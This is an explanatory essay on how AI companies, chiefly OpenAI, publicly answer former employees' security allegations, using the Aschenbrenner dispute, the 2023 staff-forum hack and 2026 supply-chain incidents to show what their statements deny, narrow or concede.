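# How AI developers publicly answer employees' security allegations, and what their answers concede

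## What employees allege and what a company reply can show

Companies that build advanced AI have things they want to keep from rivals, criminals and foreign governments. Since 2022, a number of people who worked at these companies, some of them in security jobs, have said publicly that their employers protected those things badly. The companies' responses have included brief statements to newspapers, a leaked memo and court filings. Most of these exchanges involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but Meta, Microsoft and Twitter have had them too. Twitter was a social network in 2022, not an AI developer, but its dispute with its former security chief was similar.

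Outsiders can rarely determine who is right, but they can usually compare the reply with the allegation and work out how much of the allegation the company has disputed. To do this, they need to know what could be stolen, because companies often answer an allegation about one thing by talking about another.

### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen model would cost the thief an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The weights of the largest models at that time took up terabytes, which gives defenders some chance of noticing a transfer.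 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, was referring to this kind of theft when he told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls for long periods.

Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code and design details that would help a rival build a comparable model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, finds them in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some could be shared in a short conversation at a party. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but can then use it in every later model. The value can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

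A leak of internal messages matters mostly for what staff wrote in them. In early 2023 a hacker took design details from an OpenAI staff forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times report carried by The Star. A leak of customer data (account details, uploaded files, conversations with a chatbot) is a separate matter and mostly harms people outside the company.

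So readers can infer little about one kind of loss from another. An intruder in the chat system may have no access to the weights, and copying the weights may not expose any customer data. Developers may also choose to protect these assets unequally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably protect its weights against foreign intelligence services but its methods only against lone professional hackers. The losses overlap somewhat, since a copy of the weights reveals part of how the developer made them. But a company can truthfully rule out any loss of customer data without disclosing whether its research secrets were stolen.

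### Who might take it

Both RAND reports sort attackers by the resources available for a single operation. The lowest class is an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the next is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third is a criminal group with roughly ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million. RAND puts insiders in the same class, although they have far less money and skill, because they start with access and a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The top two classes are state operations. An ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service involves about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation might involve 1,000 people over several years and up to $1 billion.

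A company's claim to be secure means very little unless it says which attackers it can stop. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that an OpenAI spokesperson answered staff complaints in November 2026 by speaking of protecting the company against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states together. Defences that stop a criminal gang may do nothing against a spy service, and the list doesn't show which of these attackers the company expects to stop.

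The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A security team will therefore see an accuser who leaves the company knowing its weaknesses as a risk, whether or not the complaint is justified.

### Two partial accounts

The company has the access logs and the investigators' reports. The employee has memories, perhaps some emails, and usually a confidentiality agreement that makes publishing any of it risky. A company reply gives outsiders a second account besides the employee's, but usually not the documents, which the employee cannot show and the company could show but mostly does not.

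A company can have good reasons for refusing to answer an allegation in detail. RAND accepts that AI companies know things about their own defences that they cannot effectively or responsibly tell outsiders, and a detailed rebuttal could show the next intruder how those defences work. But a company with something to hide can give the same reasons, and outsiders can't tell from the refusal which kind of company they are dealing with.

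Both sides have a stake in the dispute. A dismissed employee may be suing the company or defending a reputation, and may also be right. The company has customers and investors to reassure. Employees also tend to know only one part of the business, and only up to the day they left, so both accounts can be true if they describe different months.

The table sets out the main exchanges, but two of the 2026 rows need care. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the Straits Times' version of a New York Times report, gives OpenAI's answer in one line of an AI-generated summary. The October row, from Abdullahi's *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (2026), concerns dismissals rather than a security allegation.

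| Date | Company | Allegation or event | Company's answer | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Twitter | Former security chief Peiter Zatko: serious, neglected security failings | A false narrative from a man it dismissed for poor performance | Whistleblower complaint |
| June 2024 | Microsoft | Former employee Andrew Harris: managers set aside warnings of a flaw that hackers later used | Protecting customers comes first; it assesses every report with care | Press investigation |
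| July 2024 | OpenAI | Two unnamed people: a hacker took design details in 2023 and OpenAI did not tell the public | Executives' reported reason: the hacker took no customer or partner information | The Star |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner: security too weak to stop foreign theft of key secrets | It appreciates his concerns and disagrees with many of his later claims | The Star |
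| Sept 2025 | Meta | Former WhatsApp security head Attaullah Baig: far too many engineers could reach user data | Distorted claims from a man it dismissed for poor performance | Lawsuit |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Two employees: poor monitoring of new models during testing | It is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues | The Straits Times |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Dismissal of three safety researchers | They allegedly mishandled confidential information | Abdullahi |
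| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Five unnamed people: lax controls left sensitive technology within outsiders' reach | It invests heavily in security and restricts its most sensitive work | AsiaOne |

### Taking a reply apart

Most allegations combine several claims. The employee says that something happened, that a weakness allowed it, that managers knew, and that the company punished whoever complained. A spokesperson can dispute one claim and seem to have disputed them all. Readers can avoid being misled by listing the claims separately and checking the reply against each.

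A claim counts as denied only if the company contradicts the claim the employee actually made. In a narrowed denial, the company denies something narrower than the claim, or something different. An explicit admission is a fact the company states outright. An implied concession is a fact the company does not state but that must be true for its reply to be true. Anything else is unanswered, which does not count as an admission.

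Suppose an engineer leaves an invented company, Larkfield AI, in May. In July he tells a newspaper: "In March an outsider got into our chat system and copied training plans. Two hundred engineers can download the weights of our best model, and nobody logs the downloads. The company fired me because I warned the board." Larkfield replies: "The March incident did not reach customer data or model weights. We have logged every download of our weights since June. We dismissed this employee for sharing a confidential file, and his warning to the board played no part."

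| Claim | What Larkfield said | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider got into the chat system in March | "The March incident" | Conceded by implication that something happened in March; the outsider and the chat system are unanswered |
| The outsider copied training plans | The incident did not reach customer data or weights | Narrowed |
| Two hundred engineers can download the weights | Nothing | Unanswered |
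| Nobody logs the downloads | Larkfield has logged them since June | Narrowed to the time after he left |
| Larkfield dismissed him | "We dismissed this employee" | Admitted |
| It did so because he warned the board | The warning "played no part" | Denied, while conceding by implication that he gave a warning |

Larkfield flatly denied only the alleged motive for firing its former engineer. It neither confirmed nor disputed that the training plans were stolen. A newspaper could still fairly run the reply under a headline about Larkfield rejecting his claims.

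Readers are most likely to misread the statement about logging. "Since June" sounds like an admission that nobody kept logs in May, but it only suggests this, because Larkfield could add that an older system kept logs before then without contradicting itself. An implied concession is one the company cannot deny without contradicting what it has already said. Larkfield's reply makes such a concession about March, since adding that nothing happened that month would contradict its first sentence.

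The value of a "no evidence" statement depends on how likely the investigation was to find evidence. If Larkfield had said that its investigation found no sign of stolen weights, a week with good logs might have been enough to rely on that finding if the attacker was a clumsy amateur. The same finding might be weak evidence against theft by a state, since RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last years before anyone discovers them.

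### Why readers hear more than the company said

Philosophers of language have a good account of why people naturally draw the inference from "since June". H. P. Grice used the term conversational implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan takes this to mean no, though she hasn't said so. Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. When an answer seems to fall short, they conclude that the speaker must have meant something more that would make it cooperative.

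Readers also draw conclusions from what a reply omits. Grice imagined a teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy job with a letter that praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Similarly, a company that answers an allegation about stolen research with a sentence about customers invites readers to conclude that it would have said the research was safe if it could.

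*Omissive Implicature* (Swanson 2016) argues that leaving something out suggests only that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. Its being false is one such reason among many. Swanson gives the example of a U.S. Steel spokesman whom an interviewer pressed on whether convict labourers were buried at a site in Alabama. The spokesman said it was quite possible but that he was unable to confirm it. A yes would have exposed his employer to liability, so his professional duty explains why he didn't give one, whatever he believed. Swanson does think the answer revealed the truth, partly because the spokesman never added that there might be no graves, but the circumstantial evidence was already overwhelming. Such a reading is much less well supported when the omission is the only evidence.

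In Grice's account, listeners also assume that the speaker wants to help them, but a company under accusation has other aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator, who would be foolish to presume that a prisoner of war is cooperating. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) calls an implicature "safe" when listeners can reliably treat it as a matter of public record. Hints in a corporate statement are seldom safe in that sense, because the company can later disown them and correctly point out that it never stated them.

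Legal review weakens the inference further. Lawyers choose words for what they commit the client to, and may cut a true and helpful denial because nobody has finished checking it or because a lawsuit is pending. Courts have faced a related problem, which is what to infer from an answer that leaves something out. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston about any Swiss bank accounts of his own, and he answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably take this to mean he had none himself. The Court still overturned his perjury conviction, because the answer was literally true and the lawyer should have asked another question. Newspaper readers can't ask a company a follow-up question, and if a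 reporter does, the company can decline to answer.

How much a vague reply shows also depends on when the company gives it. A spokesperson with an hour before deadline may not know whether two hundred engineers can download the weights, and may have nobody to ask. In another of Grice's examples, a man who says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" is probably vague because he does not know the town. A vague reply on the day of publication is likewise consistent with ignorance. The same reply three months later, when the company has had time to check, is harder to excuse, though it still does not prove the allegation.

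Reporters also cut company statements for length and paraphrase some of what they keep. The November 2026 report that AsiaOne carries quotes some of OpenAI's answer and paraphrases other parts, including what the company said about where it keeps its weights. If such a report contains no denial, the company may not have made one, or an editor may have cut it. Without the full statement, a reader can conclude only that the newspaper printed no denial.

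## OpenAI's general disagreement with Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June, he described the company's security in Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview of about four and a half hours. In July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois answered with three sentences in the New York Times. They come across as a rejection of what he said, but only one is about security, and it contains a date that does not fit his account.

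### The allegation

Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, what he called a major security incident prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had been pressing it about security. HR gave him a formal warning, and he said someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

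He also complained that people at OpenAI would tell him security came first, but that it was never prioritized when basic measures required serious money or sacrifices elsewhere.

In this account, Aschenbrenner did not say which systems were exposed, how many people could copy the weights or what happened in the incident, and Patel, who had introduced him as a friend, did not ask. Aschenbrenner also had a commercial interest in promoting his views. He was starting an investment firm and had just released essays about where AI was heading, which, according to Fortune (2025), became his hedge fund's investment thesis. But he also admitted unflattering things, such as having been annoying and undiplomatic about security.

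### A month without an answer

OpenAI said nothing at first. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, published the same week as the interview, reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment. More than a week after the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *OpenAI #8* that he had seen no denials, but he warned readers that they had heard only one side. His summary was sympathetic to Aschenbrenner and made OpenAI look a little worse than Aschenbrenner himself had. It said that OpenAI failed to respond to the memo, although Aschenbrenner had said that the leaders who read it mostly found it helpful.

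Bourgeois's statement came when the Times reported the 2023 hack of OpenAI's staff forum. In The Star's version of the story, her statement ends after a general sentence of disagreement. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) includes one more sentence from her, the only one about security. The Star's version also lacks a few words saying that executives had informed the board about the hack. Both missing passages mention the board, so the Times may have added them after OpenAI supplied more information, but neither newspaper explains the difference. People who read only The Star would have thought that OpenAI had not specifically disputed what Aschenbrenner said about its security.

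### What the statement commits OpenAI to

Bourgeois began by saying that OpenAI appreciated "the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI". This implicitly concedes that he raised concerns as an employee, but not that they were justified, since companies often thank critics they think are wrong. The statement is consistent with his account that some leaders found the memo helpful, but it omits the warning he says he received. In the same sentence, she denied that the concerns led to his dismissal, which is a separate dispute.

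She went on to say that OpenAI disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work". Because she said "many" rather than "all", OpenAI could accept any one of his claims without contradicting her. "Since" limits the disagreement to what he claimed after leaving, whereas the memo is among the concerns he raised as an employee, which she said the company appreciates. He repeated the memo's conclusion on the podcast, so her disagreement probably extends to it, but she never explicitly said the memo was wrong. "Our work" is also broad. In the same interview he accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to long-term safety research, and her statement would still be true if OpenAI mainly had accusations like that in mind.

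The sentence missing from The Star removes some of this doubt. In it, Bourgeois said that the disagreement included "his characterizations of our security". But a characterisation combines description with judgement, and she may have disputed only the judgement. If both sides agreed that a hundred engineers could copy the weights, he might still call that egregious and she might call it normal for a research company. She may also have thought his facts were wrong, but she did not say so or identify any claim as false.

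She gave one example, "notably this incident", which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". This explicitly admits that an incident happened. The Times's two anonymous sources also said that the board knew, so readers can be fairly confident that it did. The claim that OpenAI "addressed" the incident is much weaker, because the word could mean anything from fixing the vulnerability the hacker used to holding a meeting about it.

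OpenAI said it had told the board about an incident, but Aschenbrenner's account of the memo had not accused executives of hiding a break-in from the board. He said that he took his memo to board members. A board can know about one break-in and still learn from a memo that the company is exposed to others.

| What Aschenbrenner claimed | What Bourgeois said | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| He warned about security while at OpenAI | OpenAI appreciates the concerns he raised there | Conceded by implication, without mention of a memo |
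| Security was "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of weights or key secrets | OpenAI disagrees with his characterisations of its security | Denied as a judgement; the facts behind it are unanswered |
| A major incident followed the memo by a few weeks | OpenAI dealt with an incident before he joined | Admits an incident; denies his timing only if both mean the same event |
| He then shared the memo with board members | OpenAI had already told the board about the incident | Unanswered |
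| The leadership was unhappy, and he got a formal warning | Nothing | Unanswered |
| OpenAI called security its top priority but did not act accordingly | OpenAI disagrees with "many" of his claims | Unanswered, since "many" need not include this one |

Bourgeois did not mention foreign governments, which were the subject of Aschenbrenner's allegation, so her response does not show whether OpenAI could have withstood an intelligence service in 2023. The Times may be partly responsible, because it paraphrased him as saying that OpenAI could not protect key secrets if foreign actors infiltrated the company, which leaves out the model weights. If the reporter put the allegation to her in that form, she was answering a narrower allegation than the one he had made.

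Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the same newspaper that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT, and described its security work as a journey. Both remarks could be true of a company with excellent or poor defences.

### Whether there were two incidents

Aschenbrenner said the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote an internal memo, which would mean he already worked at OpenAI. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with it before Aschenbrenner arrived, so if they meant the same event, at least one of them is wrong.

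The timing she gave fits the forum breach. The Times reported that the hack happened in early 2023 and that executives told staff about it at a meeting that April. Aschenbrenner's exact start date isn't clear from the interview or the news reports, but he said that he left just before his "cliff", when a new employee first earns shares, usually after a year. Fortune also describes his time at OpenAI as a year. Since he left in the spring of 2024, he probably arrived in the spring of 2023, around the time of that meeting or soon after.

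The simplest explanation is that there were two incidents. A hacker got into the forum, Aschenbrenner then joined and wrote his memo, and the second incident happened later in 2023. In that case, Aschenbrenner and Bourgeois were both telling the truth, and Bourgeois neither confirmed nor denied the incident he was talking about.

A footnote on Patel's page gives this explanation some support. The transcript once linked the words "major security incident" to an item that, according to the footnote, was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote does not identify the item, but if it was a report of the forum breach, that would nearly settle the matter.

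The press could easily have merged two separate events. The Times wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on a podcast, and did not explain how it knew which incident he meant. He may have told the reporter, or the reporter may have assumed it. Other outlets then stated the link more firmly. Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach led him to send his memo to the board. TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023, raising questions about foreign actors* applied his phrase "major security incident" to the forum breach and misdated the hack to April 2023, when staff heard about it.

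If the Times was mistaken, Bourgeois may have just answered the question she was asked. "This incident" would then mean the forum breach, and her statement about it would be accurate but would not address Aschenbrenner's claim. That would make it a narrowed denial, even if nobody at OpenAI intended one. It would also leave readers with an unfair impression of Aschenbrenner, because "before he joined the company" suggests that he was wrong about something he had not been there to see.

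There may instead have been only one incident, with Aschenbrenner misremembering the order of events from the previous year. He may only have confused when the hack happened with when he learned of it. If he joined after the board had heard about the hack but before staff had, he could have written the memo in his first weeks and then learned of the hack at the April meeting. The dates only just allow this, and it fits badly with his account, in which the incident "occurred" after the memo and was his reason for going to the board. He is more likely to have misremembered the month than to have forgotten why he did something that earned him a formal warning.

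Bourgeois may also have been wrong, perhaps because someone gave her the wrong start date for Aschenbrenner or the wrong date for the board's briefing. This seems the least likely explanation, because OpenAI has the personnel file and presumably the board's records, and a former director could have exposed a false date.

On balance the evidence favours two incidents, mainly because of the footnote and the likely start date. But the only direct testimony to a later one is a couple of sentences from Aschenbrenner, and it's unclear from them what kind of incident he meant. He could have been describing a break-in by a foreign government, a theft by an employee or a serious mistake that nobody exploited. So even if he was right about the order of events, his account is weak evidence that foreign spies could have stolen the weights.

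### The case for a vague answer

OpenAI had good reasons not to discuss its weaknesses in detail. Aschenbrenner had not published his internal memo, so a spokesperson who rebutted it line by line would have revealed a list of possible weaknesses and which ones the company considered real. Rebutting only the false claims would have been no safer, because readers would have assumed the rest were true. Aschenbrenner had also given OpenAI very little to rebut. The company could have confirmed or denied a specific claim on the podcast, such as that nobody logged downloads of the weights, but it could not answer "egregiously insufficient" in the same way.

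The phrase is also a judgement that depends on a disputable standard. A company could be unable to stop a leading intelligence service and still protect itself better than most businesses do. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will decide which countries are powerful, so he considers such a weakness an emergency. Someone who saw the models of 2023 mainly as tools for office work could look at the same defences and sincerely disagree. OpenAI's disagreement may have been sincere in this way, but outsiders could not tell from it how hard the weights were to steal.

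About a year had also passed between the memo and the reply, and OpenAI may have improved its security in that time. Bourgeois could have said so, but that would have conceded that OpenAI's security had needed improvement, and a lawyer might well have advised against it.

None of this explains the confusion over dates. OpenAI could have said whether any serious incident took place between Aschenbrenner's arrival and his dismissal. A yes or no would have given an intruder almost nothing useful, and OpenAI had had a month since the interview to find out. Perhaps nobody noticed that the dates conflicted, since the Times had presented the two incidents as one. Aschenbrenner could also have cleared up much of the confusion by naming the month.

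Later reporting suggests that other employees shared Aschenbrenner's concerns. In November 2026, five people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and so before Aschenbrenner arrived. Like him, they were worried about foreign governments. Employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The five are anonymous and could include Aschenbrenner, so their accounts may not be independent of his. When Reuters asked about the employees' view that management had not acted, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

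## Statements that no customer data was taken

Bourgeois was probably referring to the theft from OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023 when she spoke of an incident the company had dealt with before Aschenbrenner joined. The public learned of it in July 2024, about fifteen months after OpenAI's staff did. Much of what outsiders know about the theft, including the assurance that the hacker took no customer information, comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, and OpenAI said less in its own name.

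### What happened in 2023

The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied design details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, according to the Times story reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Those details were research secrets. The story doesn't explain how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or how many posts the hacker copied. Posts on such a forum could range from office gossip to an explanation of why an expensive experiment failed, which might save a rival from repeating it.

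Executives told employees about the theft at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. The two people said the executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. They thought the theft posed no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no links to another country's government. But some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal the technology too, as Aschenbrenner argued in his memo, and they wondered how seriously the company took security.

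Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes a one-sentence email from an OpenAI spokesperson. It said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", as it had told its board and employees the year before, and was continuing to invest in security. OpenAI gave Business Insider a fuller answer, most of which the publication paraphrased. The company said that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation and that the breach had not affected any source code repositories.

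| Point | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| The hacker copied design details from a staff forum | The two anonymous people |
| The hacker stole no customer or partner information | The two anonymous people, as the executives' reason for not telling the public |
| OpenAI did not tell the FBI | The two anonymous people |
| OpenAI told its board and employees | The two anonymous people, and OpenAI to Jackson |
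| The hacker was a private individual without government ties | The two anonymous people, as the executives' belief, and OpenAI to Business Insider |
| The breach did not affect source code repositories | OpenAI to Business Insider |
| OpenAI found and fixed the underlying issue | OpenAI to Jackson and Business Insider |

The Times quotes no spokesperson on customer data. The assurance that none was taken comes from two unnamed people, who were describing what executives thought. They may well be right, but OpenAI could disown the assurance without contradicting what its spokespeople told the Times or Jackson.

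### What each statement leaves open

If the hacker took no information about customers or partners, then this breach leaked nobody's conversations with ChatGPT and no confidential details about a partner such as Microsoft. The assurance does not cover research, employees' names and messages on the staff forum, or any passwords they had posted there. The story also reported, from the same two sources, that the hacker had taken research, but people who heard only the part about customers could easily have concluded that the hacker took nothing important.

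The statement about source code rules out a larger loss, since a thief with working code has much less to reconstruct. But researchers also describe their methods in plain prose and paste bits of code into messages. Five people told Reuters in 2026, in the report AsiaOne carries, that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, which hosts code, and Slack, a workplace chat service. It's unclear whether OpenAI already did this in early 2023 or whether the hacked forum was on Slack. At a company that works this way, though, an intruder who can read the messages may learn a great deal without opening a repository. Repositories are also separate from model weights. The Times's sources probably meant the weights when they said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses its AI, but that claim comes from the sources, not the company.

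According to the Times, OpenAI executives "believed" that the hacker was a private individual with no "known" ties to a government. In Business Insider, the company stated this as fact, although the reporter was paraphrasing and may have dropped a qualification. If the description is right, no intelligence service carried out the theft itself, but the hacker could still have sold the material to one afterwards. Ilia Kolochenko, who leads the cybersecurity practice at a law firm, told Jackson that state-backed crime groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies. A hacker hired by a state can look a lot like one acting independently.

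The Times did not report how the executives reached their belief. The FBI could have tested it, because the FBI can demand records that a private company can't, but the executives left the FBI out partly because they held that belief. Even if they were right, RAND puts lone hackers near the bottom of its scale of attackers, so if one person got into the forum without a government's help, a government could probably have got in too. The staff were worried about that possibility.

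OpenAI said that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", which admits that there had been one. The fix, if it worked, stops anyone from getting in the same way again, but it could not recover what the hacker had already copied. OpenAI did not say what the issue was, how long it had existed or whether anyone else had exploited it earlier.

The company was more specific that week about a different flaw. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reported, alongside the hack, that an engineer had discovered that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations unencrypted. OpenAI told Jackson that it had released a new version that encrypted them. Anyone with a Mac and some technical skill could check that fix, but nobody outside the company could check the forum, so OpenAI risked nothing by describing the forum's repair vaguely.

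### Why companies talk about customers

Whether a company must disclose a break-in often depends on whether personal data was taken. Under *Section 1798.82* of the California Civil Code (2022), a business must notify California residents if it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information. The law firm Constangy gives the current deadline as 30 days, and says that a business that must notify more than 500 residents must also inform the state's attorney general. Contracts can impose a similar duty. In its *Data processing addendum*, OpenAI promises to notify customers "without undue delay" of any personal data breach. Neither duty applies when someone steals a description of a training method.

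The company's lawyers will want to know early whether customer data was taken, and a spokesperson may mention that finding simply because it's available. But the California law protects residents of the state, including many of OpenAI's employees, so whether customer data was taken isn't quite the legal test.

OpenAI's conduct in the spring of 2023 fits this pattern. On 20 March a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed some payment details, but not full card numbers, of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that strangers had seen the data of extremely few people. Within days it explained the bug publicly in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, contacted the affected users and apologised. The next month it told its staff, but not the public, about the deliberate theft of research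 from the forum. OpenAI could hardly have kept the bug quiet, though, because users could see it and the company had taken ChatGPT offline.

It makes sense to give personal data this priority because people who hear about a breach in time can cancel a card or change a password. When California's legislators drafted the state's notification law, they wrote that victims of identity theft must act quickly to limit the damage.

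When research secrets are stolen, the direct victim is the company, which already knows about the theft and can't cancel a method the way a customer can cancel a stolen card. The theft may affect no customers, however valuable the method was, so a company that measures breaches by the number of customers affected will count even the theft of its best idea as causing no loss.

Whether people outside OpenAI needed to know is harder to say, because it depends on how much harm someone else could do with the technology. In 2023 the executives had a reasonable case for thinking it was not much. Even a year later, Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's spokesperson was calling the protection of its technology, data and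 people "a matter of national importance". If the company believes that, the fact that no customer data was taken is no longer much of a reason to keep a theft of research from the authorities.

### What finding nothing is worth

Companies often say that an investigation found no evidence of theft. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this should reassure an outsider. Suppose the outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder stole research secrets, and the company then investigates and finds nothing. Suppose also that the investigation never reports a theft that didn't happen.

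Suppose thieves took customer data from 300 of 1,000 companies in this position. If investigations detect 90% of thefts, they miss 30. They also find no evidence of theft at the other 700 companies. So 730 companies report no evidence of theft, and 30 of those, or about 4%, had data stolen. The table repeats the calculation for investigations that detect fewer thefts.

| Share of thefts the investigation would catch | Thefts it misses | Companies that report no evidence | Chance of theft after finding nothing |
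|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 730 | 4% |
| 50% | 150 | 850 | 18% |
| 10% | 270 | 970 | 28% |

If *p* is the starting probability of theft and *d* is the share of thefts the investigation would catch, the new probability is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. An investigation that would catch only one theft in ten lowers the estimate only from 30% to 28%. The company can truthfully publish the same sentence in all three cases.

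These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for OpenAI. The result also depends on the starting probability. If an outsider initially put the chance of theft at 60%, perhaps because the intruder had spent weeks in a research system, it would fall only to about 43% after an investigation that catches half of thefts found none.

A company could help outsiders choose better numbers by disclosing what its logs cover, how long it keeps them, who investigated, and what the investigators were allowed to examine. A system may record who signed in but not which pages they opened or what they downloaded, and 90 days of records can't show what an intruder did eight months ago. An outside firm has less reason to protect the security team's reputation, but it may have to work from the same records. Two independent investigations that each catch half of all thefts would together catch three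 quarters, which would lower the 30% to about 10%. If both rely on the same incomplete logs, the second may add almost nothing.

Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) reported that its engineers left out a setting when they split up a service in November 2025. As a result, for about three months the company lost some of the audit logs it keeps for business customers, which record events such as someone creating an access key or adding a user. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem, and OpenAI learned of it from customers in February. It could reconstruct some of the records, but could not recover who had taken each action or from which internet address. These logs had nothing to do with guarding model weights, so the episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's defences there. But an investigator who searched them for an intruder's address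 could have found nothing even if an intruder had been active that January.

In its email to Jackson about the forum breach, OpenAI gave no information about logs or investigators. This matters for the claim that the hacker got no further than the forum. OpenAI could have been nearly certain of that if its logs were complete, but if they were poor, it might only have known that it had seen no sign of the hacker elsewhere. The missing information hardly matters for the design details, because the anonymous sources said that the hacker took them.

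### A wider form of words in 2026

On 31 March 2026, hackers published malicious versions of Axios, a software library that many programmers use. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded one and ran it. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. No employee had made an allegation, and the case is useful here only because OpenAI's statement covered much more.

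Ten days later, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Intellectual property would normally include research secrets, which the 2023 assurance about customers left out. OpenAI gave some of its grounds, saying it had hired an outside forensics firm, which it did not name, and had concluded from the timing and order of steps in the automated process that the hackers had "likely" not obtained the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had misconfigured the process, which fetched whichever version carried a certain label instead of one exact version and had no waiting period for newly released software.

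The statement was broad, but finding no evidence of a theft does not rule one out. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news outlet Axios, which is unconnected with the library, reports that Google linked the hacking campaign to a North Korean group, and state hackers are among the hardest to detect. OpenAI itself blurred the distinction by answering "No" to the question of whether the incident had compromised its products or user data, and then explaining that it had found no evidence of this.

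It would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not using the same wording about the forum. If the anonymous sources were right, it would have been false to say that nobody had compromised its intellectual property in 2023. OpenAI also had little choice but to explain itself in April 2026, because it needed Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

A month later, OpenAI had to narrow its wording. Malware in another library, TanStack, had infected two employees' devices, and the attackers had used the employees' access to steal credentials from some of the company's internal code repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its "production systems", where in April it had written "our systems". The April wording would have been very hard to defend after the theft. The two sentences were otherwise almost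 identical, so a customer who had read the first could easily have taken the second to be just as broad.

The May statement also shows how little a company may promise when it says it has fixed something. OpenAI had said in April that it had addressed the root cause, a badly configured process. In May it was still rolling out related protections across the company, and the two infected devices did not have them yet. "Identified and fixed the underlying issue" could likewise have been true of the forum while related protections were still incomplete.

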